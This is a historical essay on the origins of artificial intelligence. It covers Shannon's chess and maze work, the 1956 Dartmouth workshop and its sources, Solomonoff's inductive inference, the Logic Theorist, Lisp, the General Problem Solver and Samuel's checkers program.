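| White's move | Score after reply 1 | Score after reply 2 | Score after reply 3 | Minimum |
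|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | +3 | +1 | +2 | **+1** |
| Second | +9 | +6 | −4 | −4 |
| Third | −1 | +5 | 0 | −1 |

White should choose the first move. The second has the best single outcome and the best average, but Black would reply with the move that leads to −4. For a deeper tree, the program starts with the final positions and works backwards, taking the minimum score for Black's moves and the maximum for White's.

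Stanford University credits Shannon's paper with first proposing an evaluation function and minimax for chess programs, but the reasoning behind minimax was older. Shannon cited the 1944 book on game theory by von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern for the proof that every chess position is a win for one side or a draw if both play perfectly.

Shannon called a program that examines every move to a fixed depth "type A", and expected it to be slow and weak. Looking three moves ahead for each side means evaluating about a billion positions, which takes more than 16 minutes a move at a million positions a second. The program can also stop in the middle of an exchange of pieces. If the last move it examines is White's capture of a queen, it scores White as a queen ahead, even when Black can take White's queen in reply.

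A "type B" program follows checks, captures and threats until the position settles down, and ignores moves that look pointless. Shannon took this idea from human players. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot had asked chess masters to think aloud, and in one case a master considered only 16 lines of play and 44 positions. The difficulty is rejecting bad moves without also rejecting sacrifices, which look bad but may be brilliant. Shannon thought type B would play a fairly strong game. According to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Claude Shannon*, it was the more popular type until the 1970s, when faster computers and more efficient search made type A stronger. Most later programs are closer to type A but keep some selectivity.

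Shannon wrote that the chief weakness of his chess machine was that it would not learn from its mistakes. A second program could vary the numbers in the evaluation function and keep those with which the machine won the most games, but he doubted that this was practical. Samuel's checkers program soon adjusted numbers of this kind.

### A mouse in a maze

Shannon built a machine that learned, though in a very limited sense. Its mouse, Theseus, was made of wood, with copper whiskers and a bar magnet inside. Time's *Mouse with a Memory* described it for the public. The maze had 25 squares and aluminium partitions that Shannon could rearrange among 40 slots. A motor-driven magnet under the floor, controlled by telephone relays, pulled the mouse along. According to the blog post *Shannon's Mouse*, the relays stored two bits for each square, enough to record one of four directions, or 50 bits in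 all.

On its first run the mouse explored by trial and error, and the relays recorded the direction in which it last left each square. This rule removes dead ends from the route. If the mouse goes east into a dead end, comes back and then leaves to the north, "north" replaces "east". On a second run it went straight to its goal, though not necessarily by the shortest route. Theseus kept its solution, whereas Ashby's homeostat had to start its search again whenever an old situation returned. But the stored directions were no help in a maze with different walls.

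An earlier version had appeared at the eighth Macy conference in 1951, and *Maze-Solving Mouse* dates its construction to 1950. There is little evidence for an admirer's claim, quoted in MIT Technology Review's *Mighty Mouse*, that Theseus "inspired the whole field of AI". Sugimoto shows in *Claude Shannon's Maze Solving Machine* that Bell Laboratories first regarded the mazes as experiments in telephone switching, especially in memory for switching systems, and only gradually reinterpreted them. Time explained to its readers that a telephone call also has to be routed through a network.

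The chess paper's effect is easier to trace. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who did much to create symbolic AI, discussed it in detail in their 1958 paper on chess programs. Turing had written in 1948 that intellectual activity consists "mainly of various kinds of search", an idea that Newell and Simon later made popular, but his report was still unpublished when they began. Search therefore entered symbolic AI partly through Shannon, and speech engineers brought his statistics of English into machine learning. In 1955 Shannon put his name to the proposal for the Dartmouth workshop.

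## The Dartmouth proposal and the summer of 1956

The proposal was the idea of John McCarthy, a 27-year-old assistant professor of mathematics at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, though Shannon was the best known of the four people who signed it. In *The Dartmouth Workshop*, McCarthy traced his interest to a September 1948 symposium in California where speakers compared the brain with the computer. He tried to design intelligent finite automata, but disliked the results and did not publish them.

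In the summer of 1952 Shannon supported McCarthy and Marvin Minsky in his group at Bell Laboratories. Minsky, another young mathematician, had already built a small learning machine that imitated a network of nerve cells. McCarthy worked on a more abstract problem. Given a Turing machine M and an output s, he wanted to find an input p for which M(p) = s. Many problems have this form. For example, if M prints "yes" only when its input is a correct proof, then finding a proof means finding an input that makes M print "yes". A program could try one input after another, but this would usually take far too long, and McCarthy was not satisfied with it.

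### A bolder name

In 1952, Shannon and McCarthy began to collect papers by post for a book, *Automata Studies* (1956). It has thirteen papers in three parts, on finite automata, Turing machines and the synthesis of automata. The book includes Kleene's paper on regular events, von Neumann's on unreliable components, and Shannon's on a universal Turing machine with only two internal states. The last part comes closest to machine intelligence. In it, Ashby discusses an "intelligence-amplifier" and the British researcher Albert Uttley discusses machines that imitate conditioned reflexes.

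McCarthy wrote in *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987) that many of the papers seemed "pedestrian" to him, and he was disappointed that so few were about making machines behave intelligently. His complaint also applies to his own paper, which was about inverting functions defined by Turing machines. Shannon had wanted a modest title and ruled out any phrase that suggested machine intelligence. For the summer project, McCarthy wanted to "nail the flag to the mast" and chose "artificial intelligence". He vaguely remembered seeing or hearing the term before, but nobody has found an earlier use. The Rockefeller Archive Center, which keeps the records of the foundation that funded the project, calls the proposal the first known use.

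In a late-1980s review of the essay collection *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy explained why he had avoided the term "cybernetics". He thought cybernetics concentrated too much on analog feedback, and he did not want to have to accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him. The first reason fits the steering gear and the homeostat fairly well, but not McCulloch and Pitts's nerve nets, which were digital and which cyberneticians had discussed for a decade. McCarthy kept more distance from Wiener than from Wiener's colleagues. He invited Bigelow, who had worked on the anti-aircraft predictor, and the early list of possible guests included Ashby and Selfridge.

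No known letter or memo from 1955 gives these reasons, so they rest on McCarthy's memory three decades later. His memory was not always exact. He wrote in 1987 that he came to Dartmouth in February 1955, but in 2006 that he came in 1954. He also recalled that he and Nathaniel Rochester, who ran a research department at IBM, recruited Minsky and Shannon for the project during the summer of 1955, when McCarthy was working for Rochester. But Grace Solomonoff, the widow of participant Ray Solomonoff, writes that McCarthy had first approached the Rockefeller Foundation in February. In June, he and Shannon discussed possible participants with Robert Morison, the foundation's director of biological and medical research.

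### The conjecture and the seven problems

In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, dated 31 August 1955, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues asked for funding for ten people to work together for two months. They started from the conjecture that every feature of intelligence, including learning, could in principle be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They expected a significant advance on at least one problem in one summer.

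The conjecture assumes that a precise description exists and that a machine can follow it. Turing's universal machine had already made the second assumption plausible. The first is more doubtful, because people who can recognise a face usually cannot explain how they do it. But the conjecture also covers learning, and a programmer who can describe exactly how a machine should learn doesn't have to describe what it learns. Today's neural networks work this way, with a training procedure that fits on a page producing a skill that is stored only in billions of weights.

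The organisers listed seven problems:

1. **Computers.** A programmer can make a computer simulate any machine that can do a given job. The main obstacle is writing the program, although existing computers may also be too slow and have too little memory.
2. **Language.** Much of human thought may consist of manipulating words by rules of reasoning and conjecture.
3. **Neuron nets.** How can one arrange idealised neurons so that they form concepts?
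4. **The size of a calculation.** How can one measure how much work a problem requires?
5. **Self-improvement.** A truly intelligent machine will probably improve itself.
6. **Abstractions.** How can a machine form them from sensory and other data?
7. **Randomness and creativity.** Creative thinking may differ from merely competent thinking by a controlled amount of randomness.

The second problem has the most in common with later symbolic AI. The organisers suggested that forming a generalisation means adding a word to the language, along with rules for using it. For example, someone who adds "mammal" with the rules that whales are mammals and that mammals breathe air can conclude that whales breathe air. The organisers admitted that nobody had made this idea precise or worked out examples.

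The fourth problem was how to measure the difficulty of a calculation. Trying every possible answer takes far too long when the choices multiply as they do in chess, but showing that a cleverer method is more efficient requires such a measure. Shannon and McCarthy had some partial results on this.

The organisers acknowledged considerable earlier work on neuron nets, naming Rashevsky's group, Pitts and McCulloch, Farley and Clark, and Uttley, among others. They thought the subject now needed more theory. Their acknowledgement documents the influence of work from the 1930s and 1940s on the proposal that gave AI its name.

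McCarthy later claimed that the meeting gave the first public emphasis to programming computers instead of building special machines. This is hard to accept without qualification, since his fellow organiser Shannon had published *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* in 1950, and Turing made the same point that year. However, when McCarthy asked the members of a historical panel, around 1979, whether they had read Turing's paper early in their AI work, none said they had. If they remembered correctly, they arrived at the idea without it.

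Histories often quote a further sentence as part of the proposal, which defines the problem of artificial intelligence as getting a machine to act in ways that people would consider intelligent in a human. The sentence comes from a mailing list of interested people that McCarthy sent out after the workshop. Some copies of the proposal now have this list at the end, but Grace Solomonoff notes that the sentence is missing from her husband's copy.

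### The organisers' own plans

The organisers also described what each of them wanted to work on, and three of the four plans involved models of the brain.

Shannon's plan was the only one about information theory. He had proved how reliably a sender can transmit messages over a noisy line, and now wanted similar results for computing with unreliable parts, which von Neumann had also studied. He also wanted to study networks in which information travels round closed loops. His second topic was learning. Because an animal adapts to the simple features of its surroundings before the complicated ones, he proposed to design a series of artificial environments, starting with very easy ones, and a matching brain model for each. He contrasted this with the usual talk of machines that prove theorems, write music or play chess.

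Minsky thought it easy to build a machine that learns by trial and error, but expected such a machine to progress "only through painfully slow steps" unless it could form abstractions. He wanted it to connect abstractions about what it senses with abstractions about what it does, so that it could predict how each action would change its surroundings. It could then try out solutions in an internal model of the world before acting. Its first real attempt would look clever or even imaginative to an observer. This resembles what is now called model-based reinforcement learning, though the two ideas may not be historically connected. Minsky hoped to be close to programming the machine by the summer of 1956. Hertog (2026), in Dartmouth's alumni magazine, quotes this hope as evidence of McCarthy's optimism, but it comes from Minsky's plan.

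Rochester wanted to make machines original. He took his theory of thinking from Kenneth Craik's idea of small-scale mental models, citing Craik's 1943 book. In Rochester's version, a person solves a familiar problem by running such a model and checking whether it predicts the desired result. If every reasonable action fails, the model must be slightly wrong, and the person needs a hunch to correct it. Randomness could supply the hunch, but only with guidance. Rochester pointed out that a computer executing a random instruction once every 10,000 steps would soon descend into chaos or stop.

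Nathaniel Rochester had been using computer simulations of neurons to try to learn from the brain how to guide randomness. By August 1955 he had concluded that too many of the links between neurons and problem solving were unknown for this to work yet. He planned next to write a program directly for some limited class of problems that require originality. At least one organiser was therefore already moving from nerve nets to programs a year before the workshop.

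McCarthy hoped to design an artificial language that a computer could use. He argued that trial and error with sensations and movements would never produce very complicated behaviour, and that people get further because they make conjectures in words and test them. English allows short arguments, can describe other languages, and lets speakers talk about their own progress on a problem. Existing logical languages lacked some of these advantages, and McCarthy wanted his to combine them. Of the plans in the proposal, his had the least to do with the brain, and it anticipated his later work in symbolic AI.

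### The money

The budget included $1,200 for each of six participants, $700 for each of two graduate students, and smaller sums for travel, rent and secretarial help. The stated total is $13,500, but the items add up to $13,000. IBM and Bell Laboratories were expected to pay their own employees.

Morison replied on 30 November 1955 with an offer of $7,500 for five weeks. In a letter that the Rockefeller Archive Center quotes, he called the grant "a modest gamble" on a field that his colleagues still found hard to grasp clearly. The Foundation granted about 56 per cent of the amount in the proposal, although McCarthy remembered in 1987 that he had asked for $15,000 and got half. Five weeks was only the length that Morison had offered to pay for, but the Center gives it as the length of the workshop.

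McCarthy later said the small grant was one reason the group did not work together as he had hoped. But he also doubted that they had spent all of the $7,500, so the amount can't have been the main difficulty. The timing may have mattered more, because the money arrived in December, after most people had made firm plans for the summer. McCarthy wrote in 1987 that they should have waited until 1957. By 2006 he thought the main reason was that the participants had their own research agendas and were not "much deflected from them".

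### Eight weeks in Hanover

Minsky was more hopeful beforehand. In March 1956 he wrote to the other organisers that by the start of the project they would all be in "unprecedented agreement on philosophical and language matters". He also recommended Ray Solomonoff in the letter as a "best buy". Solomonoff worked for a small research company in New York, had studied with Rudolf Carnap, as Pitts had, and filled notebooks with other people's ideas as well as his own. Minsky thought Solomonoff's presence might make the project's report almost effortless to write.

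Nobody wrote the report, but the best records of the summer are the notes of Solomonoff and Trenchard More, a student of Rochester's who came for three weeks because Rochester was busy with a new IBM computer. According to Solomonoff's notes, the workshop lasted "roughly eight weeks", from about 18 June to 17 August, though many histories give six. The participants met on the top floor of the mathematics department. One afternoon they used the department's large dictionary to look up "heuristic", which means a rule of thumb that often helps but is not certain to.

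In May, McCarthy had told the Foundation to expect eleven people, six of them for the full period. Two of those six, Donald MacKay and John Holland, never came. Solomonoff listed 20 people who attended, identifying one only as another participant's friend. The list is probably incomplete. Grace Solomonoff, citing the historian Ronald Kline, adds Farley and Clark, who had simulated a trainable network in 1954, and Bernard Widrow, who later helped develop the least-mean-squares rule. More's list has 32 names, including Wiener and Pitts, but he included people because they were interested or someone had suggested them, so the list is not evidence that either man came.

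Most participants stayed only briefly, and a typical session had three to eight people. More recorded only four in the week of 16 July: himself, McCarthy, Solomonoff and Tom Etter. The following Tuesday there were seven, including Ashby and McCulloch. Grace Solomonoff writes that only McCarthy, Minsky and her husband stayed throughout. But Minsky evidently missed some sessions, since More did not record him at all in the week of 16 July.

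The surviving notes give the dates of these talks and discussions, most of which also appear in the *Directory of Box A*, an index of Solomonoff's papers:

| Date | Speaker | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 10 July | Solomonoff | A machine that learns to predict from examples |
| 23 July | Ashby | The homeostat |
| 24 July | More | Programs for deductive proofs |
| Late July | McCulloch | Carnap, Turing machines and the brain |
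| 6 August | Samuel | Checkers and learning |
| 7 August | McCarthy | Chess, and studying one problem in depth |
| 8 August | Alex Bernstein (IBM) | A chess program |
| 13 August | Minsky | A machine to prove theorems in geometry |
| 15 August | Bigelow | The danger of talking too vaguely about programs |
| 17 August | Solomonoff | His learning machine again |

The table leaves out Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who came for only a few days, but McCarthy remembered them as the stars of the summer. They presented the Logic Theorist, a program that proves theorems in logic. Only they and Samuel had results from running programs. The historian Thomas Haigh writes in *Conjoined Twins* that Newell claimed to have already solved many of the problems the others were still considering.

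The group never agreed on a joint project. On 7 August, with ten days left, McCarthy asked about one on chess, and Solomonoff wrote down the replies. Shannon was interested in chess but did not think it very relevant to artificial intelligence. Selfridge was unenthusiastic but would go along with it. Samuel thought checkers would do just as well. Rochester preferred problems from a textbook on probability, and Minsky was "very much against chess" and wanted more interest in his own work on geometry.

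Individual exchanges were more productive. McCarthy recalled that Bernstein's talk led him to invent what is now called alpha-beta pruning, a way to shorten a minimax search. In the earlier chess example, White's first move guarantees a score of at least +1. If the first reply to another move brings the score down to −1, White can reject that move without checking other replies. Bernstein was not convinced at the time. Minsky's idea for a geometry machine also reduced the search. The machine would draw a diagram and try to prove only statements that were true in it. It would abandon a line of proof that required two angles to be equal if they were clearly unequal in the diagram. Rochester took the idea back to IBM, where Herbert Gelernter had a working geometry program by 1959. McCarthy adopted Newell and Simon's way of storing expressions as lists, which became part of his programming language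 Lisp.

### An inductive inference machine

Ray Solomonoff wrote 175 pages that summer about induction, or making predictions from past examples. He condensed them into a paper, *An Inductive Inference Machine*, and circulated it in August. *The Dartmouth AI Archives* also contains a corrected version that he sent to Simon in December.

The machine would work with arrays of symbols. It would look for patterns in correctly worked examples, use them to predict the missing part of a new example, and rate each pattern by how well it had predicted before. After enough worked additions, for instance, it should be able to complete a new one. The symbols could also be program code, so the machine might learn to improve its own methods. After the talk on 10 July, Shannon suggested simulating the procedure by hand. McCarthy worried about how long some of the searches would take. Minsky was happy to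 add special-purpose mechanisms wherever they helped, but Solomonoff strongly opposed this.

McCarthy disliked probabilistic methods, but he gave Solomonoff an idea that led to a theory of probability. Solomonoff recalled in 1997 that McCarthy had given a talk arguing that every well-defined mathematical problem amounts to inverting a Turing machine, the subject of McCarthy's work at Bell Laboratories. Solomonoff asked how one could continue a long sequence of symbols that described events in the world. The next day McCarthy asked him to imagine a computer in an old house that had printed this sequence and was about to print another symbol, and asked whether he would not bet that the next symbol would be right too. Solomonoff gave this account four decades later, but he discussed the idea in a note dated 23 July 1956, adding that it "may, indeed, work".

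Many programs can print the same sequence and then continue differently, so one needs a way to choose among them. In the theory that Solomonoff published in 1964, shorter programs count for more. In outline, the weight of a sequence x is

P(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p)

where the sum runs over the programs p whose output begins with x, and the lengths are in bits. Suppose the sequence so far is 01010101. A program of 20 bits prints 01 forever, and one of 25 bits prints the same eight symbols and then only 1s. The first has a weight of 2^(−20), which is 2⁵ = 32 times that of the second. If these were the only two programs, the next symbol would be 0 with a probability of 32/33, or about 97 per cent. In practice one would need to consider every possible program, and no procedure can do this exactly. The theory nevertheless became a foundation of algorithmic information theory, which measures how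 complex an object is by the shortest program that produces it.

### From nerve nets to symbols

Grace Solomonoff writes that researchers commonly regard the workshop as the point at which Newell and Simon's symbolic programs replaced brain models. The dated talks partly support this. Four of the August speakers discussed board games or geometry, and no dated talk was about training a neural network. But Newell and Simon had started about two years earlier, and Rochester had already decided to change direction. In September, researchers met again at an engineering symposium on information theory in Massachusetts. The proceedings contain two papers that Grace Solomonoff connects with the summer, one on the Logic Theorist and one by Rochester and colleagues on simulated neurons. She also notes that McCarthy's summary and her husband's paper missed the deadline.

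Minsky's change of direction was clearer. He had written his thesis on neural nets and described a trainable machine in the 1955 proposal, but by 1957 he was mainly interested in symbolic programs. After Ray Solomonoff's death, Minsky wrote that Solomonoff's early ideas about symbolic induction had "completely replaced" his own approach. In 2011 he explained that neural nets only learned correlations, whereas Solomonoff's method was to consider the possible meanings of different arrangements of symbols.

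Minsky's statements count as documented influence because he was describing his own work. But he made them more than fifty years later, one of them in a memorial tribute, and Grace Solomonoff quotes nothing from 1956 in which he says the same. On 6 July, four days before Solomonoff's first talk, Minsky was already writing about a machine that would prove theorems in logic. The two men had been friends for years, though, so Solomonoff may well have influenced him earlier, in conversation. Minsky told the writer Pamela McCorduck that he had also worked through a geometry proof by hand, following the procedure he planned for his machine, and that this was why he had taken the Logic Theorist so calmly. That work may also have contributed to the change.

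Minsky adopted Solomonoff's use of symbols but not his interest in probability. The disagreement over probability was sharper that summer than the one between symbols and nerve nets. McCarthy feared that probabilistic methods would make the search unmanageable. Selfridge replied that learning required some statistics and that for certain machines deductive logic was "rather useless". Solomonoff thought that one badly chosen example could permanently mislead a machine that didn't use probabilities but would barely affect one that did. Most of the others preferred deduction, and Solomonoff was the only one who worked entirely on probabilistic induction.

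The field as a whole did not change course in 1956. Haigh cites a citation analysis in which connectionist work was more prominent than symbolic work through the 1950s and into the early 1960s, and fell far behind only in the 1970s and 1980s. At a 2006 symposium of the AAAI, the American association of AI researchers, a questioner asked whether people had exaggerated the break (AAAI, 2006). Simon's student Edward Feigenbaum said he had not sensed a break at the time, and McCarthy said the field had been diverse before and remained so afterwards. But Selfridge, according to rough notes of the discussion, apparently thought that people had treated earlier work as if it had never existed, and called this a "terrible tragedy".

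### Founding event or myth

Ray Solomonoff was unimpressed when the workshop ended. He wrote that it "wasn't very suggestive" and that it had shown him how poor most of the thinking in the field was. He valued having written his own paper and meeting some interesting people, and he conceded that the others might eventually invent a thinking machine by working on more and more interesting special problems. Trenchard More's notes from the time are warmer, and he felt that many of the participants had influenced him.

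McCarthy agreed with Solomonoff about the direct scientific results, which in 1987 he called "meager", though perhaps no worse than those of many conferences. He said there had been no real joint work. He thought the name "artificial intelligence" had mattered more, because it committed researchers to a long-term goal. As evidence, he recalled that in 1958 he and Minsky told Jerry Wiesner of MIT that they wanted to start an artificial intelligence laboratory, and Wiesner was enthusiastic when they might have expected a blank stare. This is McCarthy's own recollection, and he had chosen the name himself. Wiesner also had another reason to agree, because both men already had good reputations.

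Others have emphasised the personal contacts. Minsky (2011), in *The beginning of the artificial intelligence community*, said that the meeting created a new community and was where "we first met Newell and Simon and Selfridge and Solomonoff". But Minsky had recommended Solomonoff to the other organisers months earlier, and Grace Solomonoff writes that he already knew Selfridge well. McCarthy had also visited Newell and Simon in Pittsburgh before the workshop. The meeting usefully strengthened a network that already partly existed. Minsky, for example, began to visit the RAND Corporation in the summers because Newell and Simon worked there part of the time.

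The strongest claims for the workshop's importance come from institutions. Dartmouth's *The Research Conference Where AI Began* calls it the birth of the field. A University of Sydney article (2024) compares it to a "mythical Big Bang" and traces neural networks and deep learning back to that summer. The article is wrong about neural networks, which predate the workshop. The proposal acknowledges considerable earlier work on them, and Minsky had built his learning machine several years before.

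Some historians are much more sceptical. Kline (2011), in *Cybernetics, Automata Studies, and the Dartmouth Conference on Artificial Intelligence*, used unpublished archives and called the usual story "a piece of AI mythology". Jonnie Penn's *Animo nullius* draws a parallel with *terra nullius*, the legal fiction by which colonial powers treated inhabited land as belonging to no one. Haigh describes artificial intelligence as a brand that researchers at a few elite institutions used to attach their work to a lofty goal and win support for it. The brand absorbed existing research on automata and neural networks, and in the 1960s its leaders excluded some of that research.

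Haigh's description seems the most accurate because it explains how a thinly attended summer without a joint result could still matter, and it matches McCarthy's judgement that the name was the main achievement. However, good research did not require the name. Newell and Simon, who had brought the most advanced program to Dartmouth, went on calling their work "complex information processing" for some years.

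## Programs that reason with symbols

Newell and Simon brought the Logic Theorist to Dartmouth. The program proves theorems in the propositional logic of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*, the book that had supplied part of McCulloch and Pitts's notation. The memoir *Allen Newell* dates the idea to December 1955, after the RAND Corporation had transferred Newell to Pittsburgh to work with Simon. Cliff Shaw of RAND was the third member of the team, and the program ran on RAND's computer, the JOHNNIAC.

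### Working backwards from the theorem

The program keeps a list of expressions that it may take as true, such as "(p or p) implies p". Some are axioms and others are theorems it has already proved. Given a new expression to prove, it has to find a series of steps that leads there from the list. The rules of logic permit far too many steps to try them all, which is the difficulty Turing had foreseen for a child machine with built-in logic. Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958), in *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, describe four methods, which the program tries in a fixed order, starting from the goal:

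1. **Substitution.** Turn a listed expression into the goal by replacing its variables, or by exchanging a connective for its definition. By definition, "A implies B" means "not-A or B".
2. **Detachment.** If the goal is B and the list contains "A implies B", try to prove A.
3. **Forward chaining.** If the goal is "a implies c" and the list contains "a implies b", try to prove "b implies c".
4. **Backward chaining.** If the goal is "a implies c" and the list contains "b implies c", try to prove "a implies b".

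The first theorem in the second chapter of *Principia*, "(p implies not-p) implies not-p", follows from an axiom by substitution alone. Replacing p with not-p in the axiom "(p or p) implies p" gives "(not-p or not-p) implies not-p", which is the theorem because "p implies not-p" is defined as "not-p or not-p".

A slightly later theorem, "p implies p", takes more work, although it looks simpler:

| Method | Expression it uses | Result |
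|---|---|---|
| Substitution | none similar enough | failure |
| Detachment | "p implies (q or p)" | new problem: prove p |
| Forward chaining | "p implies (p or p)" | new problem: prove "(p or p) implies p" |
| Substitution, on the last problem | the axiom "(p or p) implies p" | proof complete |

In the second row, the program puts not-p for q and gets "p implies (not-p or p)", which is by definition "p implies (p implies p)". Proving p would therefore complete the proof, but p could be any statement, true or false, so this attempt fails. The third row works because p implies "p or p", which in turn implies p.

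Detachment and chaining replace one problem with another of the same kind, so the program can apply all its methods again. The open problems soon form a branching tree, which heuristics keep small. The program describes each expression by features such as its number of different variables and how deeply its brackets nest, and attempts substitution only in expressions with descriptions similar to the goal's. About one in ten passes this test. The program also uses the goal to work out which substitution it needs. To get "r implies (r or r)" from "p implies (q or p)", it must replace p with r, because the first variables have to match. The team's original report, *The Logic Theory Machine*, contrasts such heuristics with the systematic algorithms that computers ordinarily ran.

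### Fifty-two theorems

Newell and his colleagues gave the program the axioms and then the first 52 theorems of the chapter in order, and let it add each theorem it proved to its list. It proved 38. About half the proofs took less than a minute each, and most of the others took one to five minutes, but a few took 15 to 45 minutes. The time rose sharply, perhaps exponentially, with each additional step in the proof.

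Most of the 14 failures came when the program ran out of time or memory. The JOHNNIAC performed about 15,000 operations a second and had 4,096 words of fast storage. After 23 minutes the program had not proved that "p or (q or r)" implies "(p or q) or r". One of the 14 theorems was beyond its methods, and the team suspected the same of another. A larger computer would have helped with some of the rest, though not by much if the effort grew exponentially.

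The result also depended on what was already on the list. With all the earlier theorems available, the program proved that p implies not-not-p in about ten seconds. It failed with only the axioms, but succeeded in 15 minutes when one well-chosen theorem was added. A long list could also slow the program down. One later theorem took 45 minutes with all the earlier theorems on the list, because the program explored so many dead ends, but only 15 minutes with the axioms and a single earlier theorem.

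Newell and colleagues argued that success depended on heuristics rather than the computer's speed. The main exhaustive method they had devised would have needed hundreds or even thousands of years for theorems that the Logic Theorist proved in minutes. This comparison was weak because better algorithms existed. In the summer of 1958 the logician Hao Wang wrote a program for the IBM 704 that printed a proof or a disproof of any formula in propositional logic. It took the formula apart one connective at a time until only variables remained, so it always finished, and it proved the propositional theorems of *Principia Mathematica* in minutes. Heuristic search was therefore unnecessary for propositional logic, but Turing had shown in 1936 that no procedure can decide every formula in richer logics.

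### Lists, Lisp and geometry

The Logic Theorist's expressions grow, shrink and split while the program runs, so they do not fit well into fixed blocks of memory. Newell, Shaw and Simon stored them as lists instead. Each entry holds the memory address of the next one, and an entry can also point to another list. In their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon (1976) recalled that colleagues kept asking which list finally held the data, and found it strange that the lists contained only symbols that led to other lists.

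McCarthy heard about the team's list-processing language, IPL, at Dartmouth. In McCarthy (1979), *History of Lisp*, he dates his wish for a language of this kind to that summer, so the influence is documented. He had little desire to copy IPL itself, however, and preferred the algebraic style of Fortran, IBM's new language for numerical work. The IBM 704 suited lists well, because each word of its memory had room for two addresses. One could point to the first item of a list and the other to the rest. In the notation he eventually used, x + 3y + z becomes

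(PLUS X (TIMES 3 Y) Z)

Given the list (PLUS X (TIMES 3 Y) Z), the function *car* returns the first item, PLUS, and *cdr* returns the rest, (X (TIMES 3 Y) Z). A third function, *cons*, joins an item to a list.

Gelernter's geometry program was the first large application of these ideas. Gelernter and Carl Gerberich added list processing to Fortran for it, on McCarthy's advice. Like the Logic Theorist, the program worked backwards from its goal, but it also used Minsky's diagram test to drop subgoals that were clearly false. This test is safer than comparing the form of expressions because any statement that follows from the assumptions holds in every accurate diagram, so only measurement errors could rule out a provable subgoal. A diagram cannot prove a statement, so the program still had to derive each step from the axioms.

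In the summer of 1958 McCarthy chose differentiating algebraic formulas as a test problem. The derivative of u + v is the derivative of u plus the derivative of v, so the natural program calls itself on each part until it reaches single variables and numbers. The extended Fortran allowed neither functions that call themselves nor the conditional expressions needed to choose between cases, and IBM's programmers saw no need for them. McCarthy began a new language, Lisp, at MIT that autumn. He took its notation for functions from a book by Alonzo Church, though he admitted he had not understood the rest of it.

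McCarthy also wanted to show that Lisp described computation more neatly than Turing machines do. He wrote a universal function, *eval*, which computes the value of any Lisp expression, much as Turing's universal machine runs any other machine from its description. For this he had to write Lisp programs as Lisp lists, a notation he intended only for a theoretical paper. Steve Russell, a programmer on the project, noticed that *eval* could run programs in practice and coded it by hand. McCarthy still expected to replace the notation with something closer to Fortran, but a new generation of programmers preferred the lists. As a result, a Lisp program can build and change other programs as it would any other expression.

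### The General Problem Solver

The Logic Theorist's methods were specific to logic. In the late 1950s Newell, Shaw and Simon tried to separate general problem-solving methods from the details of each task, and called the resulting program the General Problem Solver. Newell and Simon derived many of its mechanisms from records of people thinking aloud while solving problems.

The program compares its present expression with the goal, picks out a difference, and looks for an operation that reduces it. If the operation does not yet apply, making it apply becomes a new goal. Newell and Simon called this means–ends analysis. *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)*, a page from a website on theories of learning, reproduces a trace in which the program turns "R and (not-P implies Q)" into "(Q or P) and R". Without its false starts, the solution is:

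| Difference from the goal | Operation | New expression |
|---|---|---|
| R is on the wrong side | swap the sides of "and" | (not-P implies Q) and R |
| "implies" in place of "or" | apply the definition of "implies" | (P or Q) and R |
| P and Q are in the wrong order | swap the sides of "or" | (Q or P) and R |

One of the false starts ended when the program reached a subgoal that was no easier than one it already had.

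Means–ends analysis has the form of negative feedback, but it reduces differences between expressions instead of errors in heading. Simon knew the engineering theory of feedback and had applied it to factory production in 1952, but this alone does not show that the General Problem Solver came from it. The program was also less general than its name suggests. For each new task, someone had to specify the possible situations, the operations, and which differences each operation could reduce.

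### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel's program chose its moves by minimax search, as Shannon had proposed for chess, but learned much of its evaluation function from play. The function was a weighted sum of features of the board:

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

The features included a player's advantage in pieces and freedom to move. Samuel chose them himself but did not know how much each should count, or even whether some should count for or against a player (Samuel, 1959, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*).

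The program learned by comparing two scores for the same position. Suppose the formula gives a position +1, but a search several moves ahead gives it +4. The search result is usually more reliable, so the formula has probably undervalued something. The program treated the difference between the scores as the formula's error and recorded, over many moves, how often each feature had the same sign as the error. It then raised the weights of features whose signs usually matched and lowered the weights of those whose signs usually did not. For practice, it played against a copy of itself whose weights stayed fixed.

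Under this method, the present and future scores would always agree if every weight were zero, even though the program had learned nothing about checkers. Samuel prevented this by fixing the weight of the piece advantage, so that the program always favored capturing pieces and keeping its own. The program also stored positions that came up often, along with their scores. When a search ended at a stored position, the program could use a score that already took later moves into account, so it in effect looked further ahead.

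After eight to ten hours of machine time, the program played better than Samuel. It later won a game against a strong American player, but Samuel conceded in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* that the program still could not beat the masters, even with better learning methods and alpha-beta pruning. Its search and hand-picked features belong to symbolic AI, while its learned weights are equally part of the history of neural networks. Its learning from play is an early case of what researchers now call reinforcement learning.

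### Thought without neurons

Newell and Simon drew on many of the same sources as McCulloch and Pitts. In their 1976 lecture they traced the idea of a symbol system from the logic of Frege, Whitehead and Russell through Turing's machine and the stored-program computer to list processing. McCulloch had asked what a number is, that people may know it, and they adapted his question to ask what a symbol is, "that intelligence may use it". They got the idea of search partly from chess, since Newell had written about a chess program before the Logic Theorist.

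Newell and colleagues left out neurons deliberately, writing in 1958 that problem solving "has nothing specifically 'neural' about it", because brains and computers can both carry out the same steps. Unlike others before them, they did not compare relays with synapses. In their view, a program explained behaviour as a differential equation explains an electrical circuit, and finding out which neurons carry out the steps was a job for a different theory. This approach had a practical advantage over the 1943 calculus because psychologists could observe which subproblems a person tried and compare them with the program's, whereas nobody could observe the net of neurons behind a proof.

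The evidence that people solve problems the way the Logic Theorist did was weak. The program depended on hints and on the order of its problems, as students do, but so might any program that reuses earlier results. Its designers knew the standard objection that two systems can do the same thing by different processes. They replied that no rival theory specified a process that worked at all. Wang soon wrote a program with a working process for logic, but its method hardly resembles a student's fumbling.

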